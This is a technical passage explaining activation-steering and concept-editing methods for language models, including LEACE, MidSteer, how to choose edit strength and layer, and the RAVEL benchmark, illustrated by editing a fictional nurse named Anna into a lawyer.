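Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between states and labels, a superscript plus denotes a pseudo-inverse, and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. The formula is easier to read for a single label. Write $c$ for the covariance between the state and the label, $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the states with themselves (assuming that it has an inverse), and $\mu$ for the average state. Then

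$$f(x) = x - a(x)\, c \qquad a(x) = \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}$$

The vector $c$ points from the mean state for other people to the mean state for nurses, so it is the difference of means up to a scale factor. The number $a(x)$ measures how much of the concept a state contains. Ordinary projection removal measures and subtracts the concept along the same direction. LEACE also subtracts along $c$, but its measurement gives less weight to parts of the state that vary a lot for other reasons.

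Suppose nurses differ from other people along (1, 0, 1), so the third number is also a little higher for nurses. Suppose also that the average state is zero and the third number has four times the variance of the others, because it reflects much besides occupation. Ordinary projection changes Anna's (4, 1, 8) to (−2, 1, 2). LEACE gives her high third number less weight as a sign of nursing, and the result is (−0.8, 1, 3.2). Both maps satisfy the covariance condition, but the average squared change over the sample is 1.6 for LEACE and 2.5 for the projection.

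Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two maps coincide if the average state is zero and the states have been whitened. Otherwise, projection removal changes more than it needs to. LEACE also accounts for the neutral level automatically, because $a(x)$ measures each state relative to the average rather than zero. However, its guarantee covers only linear formulas. A transformer's later layers are not linear, so they may still detect traces of "nurse" that no linear classifier can.

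### From removing to swapping

LEACE-Switch extends the method from removal to exchange. Instead of requiring zero covariance with the label, it reverses the sign:

$$\text{Cov}(AX + b,\, Z) = -\,\text{Cov}(X,\, Z)$$

The solution is the LEACE formula with the subtracted term doubled, $f(x) = x - 2a(x)\,c$. This is a reflection adapted to the data, and when the states are whitened and have zero mean, it is exactly the reflection described earlier.

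It also has the same limitation, because reversing the covariance for the whole sample turns nurses into lawyers and lawyers into nurses. The theory assumes that the label divides everyone into two groups, so it doesn't cover a sample that also contains plumbers and teachers.

MidSteer, short for "minimal disturbance concept steering", uses one label for each concept. $Z_1$ marks nurses and $Z_2$ marks lawyers, and someone can be neither. The condition is that the edited states must be related to the nurse label as the original states were related to the lawyer label:

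$$\text{Cov}(AX + b,\, Z_1) = \text{Cov}(X,\, Z_2)$$

The map that meets this condition with the least change is

$$A = I + W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XZ_2} - W\Sigma_{XZ_1})(W\Sigma_{XZ_1})^{+}W$$

with $b$ as before. For one source and one target, this simplifies to

$$f(x) = x + a_1(x)\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the covariances with the two labels, and $a_1(x)$ is the LEACE measurement for nurses. The map measures how much "nurse" a state contains, removes it and inserts a corresponding amount of "lawyer". If the states are already whitened with an average of zero, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the original nurse and lawyer directions, then $a_1$ is 4 for Anna and her state becomes (0, 5, 8). That is the same result as removing the projection and adding 4, except that here the formula supplies the 4.

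The edit works in one direction because $a_1$ measures only the source concept. For a lawyer at (0, 5, 8), $a_1$ is zero, so the edit changes nothing. A reflection would turn the same lawyer into a nurse at (5, 0, 8). It uses the difference between the two concepts, which is negative for lawyers, so it moves them in the opposite direction.

This protection is not absolute. If the directions still overlap after whitening, the measurement for nurses also responds to lawyers, and the edit changes the lawyers' hidden states somewhat. If the sample contains only nurses and lawyers, $c_2$ equals $-c_1$ and MidSteer becomes LEACE-Switch, so a one-way swap needs a sample with plenty of people in other jobs.

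The result also depends on the ratio of nurses to lawyers in the sample. The map moves the average nurse exactly to the average lawyer when there are equal numbers of each, but only to a point halfway between the overall average and the average lawyer when there are twice as many nurses as lawyers.

### How MidSteer performed

Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples to estimate the covariances with the labels and 50,000 to estimate the general variation. In their main test on a language model, they replaced toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat by editing the output of the attention part of every layer. They gave the model prompts that were already toxic because it often refused to write anything toxic when asked directly.

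A classifier scored the toxicity of the model's text, and another model scored its helpfulness. To check for side effects, the researchers asked for texts about sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics, and had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how much of the requested concept each text contained. They also measured how similar the model's answers to general knowledge questions were with and without the edit. Below, "plain steering" means projection-based steering without the correction for how the data vary.

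| Method and strength | Toxicity | Unrelated concepts | Similarity of answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | .371 | 8.46 | 1.00 | .117 |
| Plain steering, 3 | .369 | 8.45 | .92 | .102 |
| LEACE-Switch, 3 | .344 | 8.47 | .97 | .117 |
| MidSteer, 3 | .309 | 8.50 | .95 | .117 |
| Plain steering, 5 | .380 | 3.11 | .90 | .029 |
| LEACE-Switch, 5 | .346 | 8.47 | .95 | .116 |
| MidSteer, 5 | .281 | 8.48 | .94 | .117 |

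At strength 5, MidSteer lowered toxicity by about a quarter, from .371 to .281, without lowering the score on unrelated concepts. Plain steering at the same strength raised toxicity slightly and cut the score on unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. LEACE-Switch preserved the model's answers best but reduced toxicity less than MidSteer did.

MidSteer was supposed to replace toxicity with helpfulness, but the helpfulness score stayed at .117. On these measures, it removed some of the toxicity but added no detectable helpfulness, so the experiment is better evidence that MidSteer can remove a concept than that it can replace one with another.

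The strengths also aren't comparable across methods, because a complete swap takes a strength of 1 in MidSteer but 2 in LEACE-Switch and plain steering. At strength 5, MidSteer applies five times the change its theory prescribes, and would turn Anna's (4, 1, 8) into (−16, 21, 8) under the simple assumptions above. The edited states then no longer meet the condition that defines the method. MidSteer's best result on toxicity therefore comes partly from deliberate overshooting, though overshooting evidently does much less damage with MidSteer than with plain steering.

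The one-way property is clearest in results from SDXL, an image-generation model. All three methods turned requested horses into motorcycles. But when the prompt asked for a motorcycle, plain steering and LEACE-Switch lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

Because these maps are affine, an engineer can build them into the model's weights, so that they take no extra computing time. This is convenient for toxicity but would be a mistake for Anna, because the map would act on every token of every text and the model would also treat the other nurses on the ward as lawyers. Her map would have to run separately, and only at the tokens that refer to her.

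Even a well-fitted affine map targets an average, and the average lawyer's state may not resemble any actual lawyer's. Suppose corporate lawyers have states near (0, 5, 12) and criminal lawyers near (0, 5, 4). Anna's edited state of (0, 5, 8) lies midway between the two groups, where there may be no lawyers. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Kernelized Activation Steering* and note that changing the strength of a single fixed shift cannot solve it. Their method instead pulls the state toward examples of the target and pushes it away from examples of the source, with nearby examples counting most, so the direction of the edit depends on where the state starts.

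## Choosing where to edit and how strongly

Every operation described so far requires choosing how large an edit to make, at which layers and on which tokens. These choices depend on one another. For example, an edit that has no effect at one layer may be large enough when repeated at thirty layers. The right strength also depends on the model, and one that works in one model can ruin the text another produces.

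### Edit size in the LRC experiments

Chanin and colleagues used the same swap formula as Sakata and colleagues and also applied it at the subject token in every layer. They tried values of the strength $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and settled on 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama-2-7B.

The relative edit size is again $\beta$ times the distance between the two directions, which depends on their dot product, $c$:

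$$\text{relative edit size} = \beta\,\lVert v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}}\rVert = \beta\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

For perpendicular directions, $c$ is zero and the edit to Llama-2-7B is $0.075 \times \sqrt 2$, or about 11% of the state's length at each layer. For GPT-J it is about 7%. If "nurse" and "lawyer" overlapped enough that $c$ was 0.5, the same $\beta$ would change Llama's state by only 7.5%. So a fixed $\beta$ makes smaller edits between similar occupations than between dissimilar ones.

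These percentages understate the total change, so 11% per layer is not a small edit. The residual stream carries each edit to the next layer, where another edit adds more of the same vector. If the state's length stayed constant and no layer removed any of the addition, ten edits of 10.6% would add up to 106% of that length. The real total is hard to predict because each layer also adds its own output, which usually lengthens the state and so dilutes the earlier edits, and some layers may partly undo the change.

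An edit at a single layer has to be larger than edits repeated at every layer, partly because it happens only once. It also has to make up for information that has already spread to other tokens. Suppose someone edits "Anna" only at layer 20. In the layers below, attention has already copied some of "nurse" from her unedited state into the tokens after her name, and the edit doesn't change those copies. It only changes what attention copies from layer 20 onwards, which has to outweigh what was copied earlier. A single-layer test would therefore have penalised directions learned from later layers, so Chanin and colleagues edited every layer.

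The *Basic usage* page in the documentation for Chanin's library for the method gives example settings for both kinds of edit. To make GPT-2 place Shanghai in France, it uses a multiplier of 1.0 for an edit at layer 8 alone and 0.1 for an edit at every layer. The page warns that too large a multiplier in an every-layer edit will drown out the model's other activations, and that the right value depends on the model. If the multiplier works like $\beta$, the single-layer edit changes the state by about 141% of its length, and the every-layer edit changes it by about 14% at each layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the every-layer multipliers sum to 1.2, which makes the total strength similar to that of the single-layer edit. However, these settings are for a demonstration and don't come from a sweep.

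### Early and late layers

Even when every layer is edited, researchers must choose which layer to learn the direction from. Chanin and colleagues learned LRCs from the subject's state at each layer from 10 to 21 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, and used each one to edit all the layers. Directions from the earliest of these layers changed the output most reliably, but those from later layers were better classifiers, with accuracy rising up to layer 19. The main results use layer 17 in Llama and layer 14 in GPT-J.

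They explain the classification result by noting that in the earlier layers the MLPs have not yet added all the relevant information to the subject token. They suspect that the trade-off comes from using a single pair of layers for the subject and the answer, and suggest combining LRCs from several layers. Editing with early directions may also work better because attention copies the subject's attributes to later tokens partway through the layers. A direction that matches the state after that point may capture Anna's occupation very well but have little effect when edited, because most of the copying has already happened.

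*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also found that steering and probing worked best at different layers. Steering a model's choice between two tasks worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. So the layer with the most accurate probe is a poor default for editing, and a sweep should include layers well below it.

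The best depth varies across results for other concepts. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found that honesty steering peaked around layer 26 and compassion steering at layer 29, roughly a third of the way up. REMEDI used layer 1 of GPT-J for well-known facts and layer 12 for jobs. Language switching, described below, works best near the top of one model and in the lower half of another.

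### Why raw strengths don't transfer

If a researcher multiplies a unit vector by 20 and adds it to a hidden state, this is a 40% change for a state of length 50, but a 1% change for a state of length 2,000, which will probably do nothing. Such differences in length help explain why Klerings and colleagues needed such different strengths for Qwen and Llama.

Steering vectors vary just as much in length when researchers don't rescale them. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that their lengths differ by three orders of magnitude between model families with hidden states of similar dimension. The longest vectors had lengths of about 24 in Llama 3.2 and about 1,150 in Qwen 3.

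One solution is to express the strength as a fraction of the state's own length, as Chanin and colleagues do. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does the same, trying fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so that strengths are comparable across layers and models. The study of task preferences instead used a fraction of the average length at the layer. The two methods are nearly equivalent at the last token of a prompt, because lengths there vary little within a layer. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found that their standard deviation was only 2.5–7.3% of the average in four models. The REMEDI study cautions that lengths may vary more at names, so an edit at "Anna" should probably use the length of the state at that position.

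Another convention is to measure the strength in units of the average gap between the two groups along the direction. A strength of 1 then moves a typical nurse state to where a typical lawyer state is, and a strength of 3 overshoots by twice the gap. This compares the edit with a natural difference between texts. If nurses' and lawyers' states are 95% alike, for example, a 10% change is larger than the whole difference between them.

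### Measured edit sizes in language switching

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measured relative edit sizes while switching a model's output between languages. Srivastav collected hidden states from 20,000 English-Chinese sentence pairs at each of the 24 layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the states varied, and kept the one that best separated the languages. The edit moved states at one layer along this direction by a multiple of the average gap between the languages.

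English prompts that produced no Chinese without editing produced text with about 95% Chinese characters and little repetition when the model was edited at layer 17 with a strength of 3. The best settings were in layers 17 to 23, where effective edits had a relative size of about 0.1 to 0.4. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. At layer 18 with a strength of 5, the share of Chinese characters was 99% with the language direction and 3% with a random one.

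The best layers to edit depended on the direction of the switch. Edits at layer 12 had little effect when switching from English to Chinese, even at a strength of 3, but the reverse switch did not have this problem. English to Spanish worked in layers 5–7 and 17–21, while Spanish to English worked best in layers 12–17. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the switch to Chinese worked as early as layers 4–6. A layer that works for replacing "nurse" with "lawyer" may therefore not work for the reverse.

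In both models, even weak edits to the final layer produced a very high share of the target language, but stronger edits there quickly led to repetitive loops. When Srivastav extended the experiments to other models, strong edits in late layers remained risky, but the last layer was especially risky in only some of them.

Srivastav also used relative edit size to compare two ways of finding a direction. When the edits were matched in size, the principal component switched the language more often than contrastive activation addition did, whichever of the two languages it started from. Without the matching, a method could have seemed better just because its vectors were longer.

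The edit sizes from these experiments and from REMEDI fit together reasonably well:

| Edit | Tokens | Layers | Change at each edited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRC, GPT-J | Name | All | 7% |
| LRC, Llama-2-7B | Name | All | 11% |
| LRC library example, GPT-2 | Name | All | 14% |
| LRC library example, GPT-2 | Name | One | 141% |
| REMEDI on well-known subjects, GPT-J | Name | One | Over 100% |
| Language switching, Qwen 3.5-2B | Many | One | 10–40% |

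The LRC figures assume perpendicular directions. An edit to one token at one layer seems to need a vector about as long as the hidden state, or longer. Spreading the edit over many layers or tokens reduces each change to between 7% and 40% of the state's length. These figures come from a handful of experiments on different models and concepts, so they are better used as a starting range than as a rule.

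### A theory of steering strength

Until recently, researchers chose the strength of an edit almost entirely by trial and error. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how a model's predictions should change as the strength grows. They use a very simple model that represents each text as a single vector and turns that vector into word probabilities in one step, like the last step of a transformer. They also assume that training has made the model's probabilities exactly right, that each concept has its own set of words, and that a text contains words from only one concept.

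The steering vector is a difference of means. For each word $z$, let $M(z)$ be the average log probability of $z$ after texts with the concept, minus the average after texts without it. A word like "court" has a high $M$ if the concept is "lawyer". Adding the vector with strength $\alpha$ then changes the probability of $z$ after a given text to

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

This follows from the formula for the final layer. Suppose that only four words could follow the text about Anna, with the invented values $M = -2$ for "ward", 0 for "office", 2 for "client" and 3 for "court". Their probabilities would be:

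| Strength | ward | office | client | court | client + court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 7% | 16% | 46% | 31% | 77% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 35% | 64% | 98% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% | 100% |

As the steering gets stronger, "office" and "client" both become more likely and then less likely. A word gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average over all words, and that average rises with the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every word peaks this way, and that words outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than words inside it. The exceptions are the words with the highest $M$, which keep becoming more likely, and those with the lowest, which keep becoming less likely.

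As the edit gets stronger, the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve and levels off near its maximum. In the example, raising the strength from 2 to 5 barely increases the total probability of the lawyer words, but the model now produces "court" nearly every time instead of a mix of "client" and "court". This is why too strong an edit produces repetitive text about the right subject.

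To measure the general damage, they use cross-entropy, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. For small strengths, its increase is approximately

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \times (\text{average variance of } M)$$

where the variance is over the words that could come next. The formula has no term proportional to $\alpha$ itself, since a perfectly trained model starts at the lowest possible value. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. Any steering makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but a weak edit costs very little.

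Real transformers also have many layers and layer normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that adding the steering vector to every token at extreme strengths makes the output independent of the prompt. Normalization fixes the length of the last step's input, so eventually only the steering vector is left in it. The damage then levels off, because the model makes the same prediction for every text. Editing only "Anna" would not have quite this effect, since the other tokens keep their own states, but the state at "Anna" would become a pure "lawyer" vector and lose her name and her ten years of experience.

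### How the predictions compare with experiments

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million weights to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics, usually at a middle layer and at every token of the prompt. Individual words showed the predicted rise and fall across models and concepts. At very high strengths, a few words dominated, such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text also matched the theory, following a U-shaped curve around zero strength and levelling off at high strengths.

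Editing the final layer made the words with the highest $M$ dominant, but editing a middle layer generally did not. Edits at early layers more often favoured words unrelated to the concept.

To estimate the probability of a concept, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength, and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped, but some dipped in the middle. At some strengths, the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve had an early spike because the judge counted loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of the spike.

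Under its usual instruction, the judge counted any word related to the concept, even in nonsense. This lenient standard may explain why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a different relationship between steering strength and score. Its automated evaluators scored whole answers for a trait, coherence and relevance, at strengths from 1 to 20. A stream of lawyer words would meet the first judge's standard, but it probably wouldn't count as a convincing portrayal of a lawyer. The trait score peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily, almost to zero. Only a minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

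Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects more cleanly in *Why Steering Works*. For each question, they prepared one answer that showed the concept and a matching one that showed its opposite. They call the log odds between the two answers "preference". "Utility" is the log odds that the model gives either answer rather than something else. It falls when the model starts to write nonsense. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first grew in proportion to the strength, then grew more slowly and levelled off. Utility was highest near a strength of zero, stayed close to that level within a narrow range, and declined outside it.

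In the simple theory, the log odds between two words grow in proportion to the strength without limit, so the levelling-off must come from the rest of the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' result about normalization is one possible explanation. Xu and colleagues propose that hidden states normally stay within a limited region, and that the later layers process a state less reliably the further an edit pushes it out of that region. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

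The lenient causality score also measures preference, so it can stay high after the text has become incoherent. Chanin and colleagues judged their edits by this score and did not measure fluency separately. Their values of $\beta$ show how strong an edit has to be to change the answer, but not how well the model would have written a longer story about Anna afterwards.

### Setting the strength from the current state

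*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests two rules that set the size of the edit from the state itself. Let $u$ be a unit vector pointing from the source concept to the target, $\rho$ the state's projection on it, and $m$ a threshold between the two groups, which comes from a classifier. If $\rho$ is already above $m$, neither rule changes anything. Otherwise, the first rule moves the projection to a chosen target value $\tau$, and the second reflects it across the threshold:

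$$h' = h + (\tau - \rho)\,u \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,u$$

Suppose $m$ is 1, $\tau$ is 4 and $\alpha$ is 1. A state with a projection of −2 moves to 4 under both rules. A state at 0.5, just below the threshold, moves to 4 under the first rule but only to 1.5 under the second. A state at 3 stays where it is. This reflection avoids a drawback of the earlier one because it leaves a state unchanged if the person is already a lawyer.

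In tests that restored honesty or compassion after a malicious instruction, both rules worked about as well as a fixed vector at its best setting. But the fixed vector lowered the model's scores on three general benchmarks, led to more repetition in long conversations, and gave sharply worse results after small changes in layer or strength. The reflection did the least damage. The first rule did harm when steering Llama towards honesty, because ordinary text unrelated to honesty also fell below the threshold. The rule could likewise edit a plumber's state if it lies on the nurse side of a line between nurses and lawyers, so the rule should still apply only at Anna's name.

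Dalili and colleagues use a smooth version of this idea. They multiply the strength by

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa \cos\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the state and the target direction and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the strength changes. With $\kappa = 5$, a state with a cosine of −0.2 gets 88% of the full strength, and one with a cosine of 0.2 gets 12%. A second factor weakens the edit or turns it off when a prompt looks unlike the examples behind the direction. They added it because several other methods improved truthfulness at a substantial cost in general knowledge and arithmetic.

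Another way to choose the strength is to measure how much the edit changes the output. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) picks the largest strength from a list of candidates that keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited next-word probabilities below a limit. This is a problem for a swap, because the probabilities should change a lot at the word where the model names Anna's job. The limit makes more sense for words unrelated to her occupation, much like the penalty in REMEDI's training.

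Some methods rescale the edited state to its original length, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) does to protect the later layers. Rescaling keeps those layers' own outputs from being small next to an oversized state, but it doesn't change the state's proportions. In the earlier example, rescaling the oversized (4, 41, 8) to a length of 9 gives about (0.9, 8.8, 1.7), which has the same proportions. The next layer's normalization would have removed the extra length anyway.

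### One token, the first few or all of them

Many steering methods edit every token that the model generates. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) instead added existing steering vectors only at the last token of the prompt, or there and at the first few generated tokens. Across four models and five tasks, these short edits often kept much of the effect of editing every generated token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. In some settings, they also balanced steering effect and general abilities better than instructions in the prompt did.

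The effect of a short edit can last because later tokens attend to the edited state and because the words it produces become part of the text. If the first sentence after the edit puts Anna in a courtroom, that sentence makes the model more likely to keep describing her as a lawyer. In tasks that required a particular format in the final answer, an edit made before the reasoning began still influenced that format, even after long reasoning.

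Duration and strength partly substitute for each other. Zhu and Zhu derive conditions under which a stronger edit at one token has approximately the same effect on attention as a weaker edit at several. For multi-step reasoning, the comparative study of autoencoder features proposes a compromise in which the strength starts high and decreases with each generated token. Short edits also worked better in the hand-worked examples of Klerings and colleagues.

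These experiments mostly concern the behaviour of the whole answer. A concept swap has to attach the change to one person, so which tokens are edited matters more than how many. The study of task preferences, which is a closer match, put two tasks in one prompt, then added a preference vector to the tokens of one and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. This controlled which task the model chose, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. So vectors on different parts of one text can have different effects on the things those parts describe. Editing only one of the tasks was less effective, and when both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one worked much better than adding it.

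For Anna, the edit belongs at the second mention of her name. It must be made before the model processes the tokens that follow, or their hidden states will be computed from the old one. If the model later writes "Anna" again, the new token gets its own hidden state, which may draw on "ward" as well as on the edited name. Repeating the edit at each new mention helps keep the model from treating her as a nurse again, but each extra edit could also disrupt the text. None of these studies tested whether editing once or at every mention works better for a person's occupation.

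### Running a sweep

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a small, practical search for a layer and strength. It first tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two candidate layers from earlier work, with five test questions per setting. Among the settings with an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100, it picks the one that expresses the trait most strongly. It then tries strengths within 0.5 of the chosen one, in steps of 0.1. The search covers about 21 settings and 105 answers. With only five questions per setting, differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

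Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the model begins to put nearly all its probability on a few words or to ignore the prompt. Researchers can then search below that strength for the largest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

For a swap like Anna's in a 32-layer model, a sweep could go as follows:

1. Collect a few dozen prompts about different nurses, and set half of them aside.
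2. Measure the length of the hidden state at each name and layer, and express every strength as a relative edit size.
3. For single-layer edits, try every third or fourth layer with sizes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5. For edits at every layer, try sizes from 0.02 to 0.2.
4. At each setting, record the probabilities of "lawyer" and "nurse", and generate several sentences. Score the sentences for the new occupation, coherence and repetition, and check how probable the unedited model finds them.
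5. Repeat the promising settings with random vectors of the same length.
6. Search more finely around the best setting, then test it once on the prompts from the other half.

Occupation and coherence need separate scores, because a single overall score can hide a collapse in either one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* kept only settings with at least 90% of the coherence that the unsteered model had when given a good instruction, which is a reasonable limit for a swap too.

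| Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|
| "Lawyer" becomes more likely, but "nurse" stays ahead | "Lawyer" is far ahead, but the sentences repeat a few legal words |
| The model answers "lawyer" when asked, then writes about patients | Different prompts lead to nearly the same text |
| The new occupation disappears after a sentence or two | Punctuation or fragments replace words |
| Results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt | Random vectors of the same length also change the answer |

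A weak result at every strength suggests a problem other than strength, such as a poor direction or the wrong layer. If "nurse" becomes less likely but "teacher" or "doctor" gains as much as "lawyer", the source direction is probably working better than the target direction. When several settings pass, the safest is the one with the smallest relative edit size, provided neighboring layers and strengths also work.

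## Checking what else the edit changed

Even when a sweep finds a setting at which the model calls Anna a lawyer and writes fluently about her, the edit may have changed more than her job. Some other changes should follow from the new job, because a lawyer works in an office, meets clients and has studied law. Changes to Anna's birthplace or gender would be errors, even though both are correlated with occupation in the model's training text. The edit can also damage text unrelated to her job. Plain steering lowered the scores on unrelated concepts in the MidSteer tests, and steering too strongly can make a story incoherent.

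### Consequences and side effects

Proper consequences of an edit are hard to tell from side effects because the model learned both from words that occur together. The word "lawyer" probably appears near "office" and "he" more often than "nurse" does. Those frequencies don't distinguish the office, which belongs to the job, from the gender, which only reflects who has tended to hold it. A person has to decide which is which, and some cases are debatable, such as the Italian origins that Euler acquired when REMEDI made him an opera composer. A novelist who wants Anna to have been a lawyer all along would want her nursing degree to disappear, but a researcher studying how the model stores occupations might want to keep it.

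Asking the model for Anna's job doesn't show whether the edit changed anything else about her. If someone replaced Anna's whole hidden state with a well-known lawyer's, the model would probably name the right job, but it might also give her the lawyer's birthplace, age and gender.

### How RAVEL tests an edit

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to measure how well a method can change one attribute and leave the others alone. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type. A test of the "country" attribute of Paris goes as follows:

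1. Run the model on a text about another city, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the hidden state at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run the model on a text that asks for the country of Paris. At "Paris", take the part of the state that supposedly holds the country and replace it with the same part of Tokyo's state.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Japan".
4. Make the same replacement in texts that ask for the language and continent of Paris, and check whether the model still answers "French" and "Europe".

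Over many pairs of cities and many phrasings, this gives two scores for an attribute $A$:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \text{share of edits to } A \text{ after which the model gives the new value of } A$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \text{average, over the other attributes, of the share of answers that stay the same}$$

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big)$$

The cause score is a causality score that uses the strict criterion, which requires the new value to be the model's top prediction. If edits to the country succeed 70% of the time, and leave the language unchanged 60% of the time and the continent unchanged 80% of the time, then the isolation and disentanglement scores are both 70%.

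Because the disentanglement score averages the isolation and cause scores, a poor method can still get a moderate score. Huang and colleagues selected facts that Llama-2-7B gets right 94–97% of the time, so a method that changed nothing would have an isolation score of about 95% and a cause score near zero. Its disentanglement score would be about 48%.

The isolation score also counts every change to another attribute as an error, even one that follows logically from the edit. An edit that places Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia, but an edit with perfect isolation would leave it in Europe. Huang and colleagues note that a country entails a continent, but their aim was to measure how well attributes can be separated. Other benchmarks, such as RippleEdits, test whether an edit also updates the facts it entails.

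### Results on Llama-2-7B

The methods differ in how they choose the part of the state to replace. The most successful family is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, and copies everything along them from the other city:

$$h' = h + W^\top W\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h)$$

Training adjusts $W$ until the model answers with Tokyo's country. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, whose training also penalises changes to the other attributes. They tried the edit at each layer, always on the last token of the name, and report the best disentanglement score as a percentage. One test used entities absent from training, and the other used entities seen in training but with new phrasings.

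| Part of the state replaced | New entities | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Individual numbers, chosen by training | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, trained for isolation too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By the yardstick of 48%, the autoencoder and the probe did about as well as no edit at all, and principal components did worse. The separate cause and isolation scores are more informative than the average. These are for entities that were absent from training:

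| Attribute changed | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | MDAS: cause | MDAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Field of a Nobel laureate | 72.7 | 80.1 | 58.0 | 86.9 |
| Work location of an occupation | 27.0 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 83.7 |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 75.7 | 83.7 | 70.0 | 85.0 |

When DAS changed the city's country, it usually changed the city's other attributes too, while MDAS preserved those other attributes 83% of the time. Anyone who checked only the country would prefer DAS, because its success rate was 18 points higher.

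The laureates are the closest match to Anna, because changing a person's field from physics to medicine should leave their birthplace, birth year and gender alone. The same method can preserve these attributes in one test and change many of them in another. With new entities, DAS and MDAS both preserved the other attributes fairly well. With familiar laureates and new phrasings, DAS changed the field 82% of the time but preserved only 30% of the other answers, while MDAS changed the field 72% of the time and preserved 90%.

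In the last two rows of the table, the edited entity is an occupation, such as "nurse", rather than a person who has one. The gender that the model associates with a job (whether "The nurse left early because" continues with "he" or "she") was fairly easy to change without changing the job's duties, industry or workplace. That is encouraging for the edit to Anna, which should leave her gender the same. Her workplace may be harder to control separately, although the low scores for work location could also be due to the larger number of possible answers (128, compared with nine for gender).

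Country and language changed together under all five methods that learn from labelled examples, as did latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues think such ripple effects may be unavoidable in this model. Language and continent, however, could change independently. Part of the overlap between continent and time zone comes from the answer format, because time zone names such as "America/Chicago" usually start with the name of a continent.

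Isolation also improved with depth. When MDAS edited the country, isolation rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, although the cause score was already fairly high at layer 8. Using the same model, Chanin and colleagues found that directions from earlier layers changed the target answer more reliably. A sweep that scores only the target answer could therefore select a layer where the attributes are still mixed together.

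### Later uses of RAVEL

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. They used three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates, including field and gender. A supervised method based on MDAS reached a disentanglement score of 0.87, which they treat as the target. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best among autoencoders with a typical number of active features. Allowing more features to be active at once also helped, perhaps because having too few active features forces several concepts to share one.

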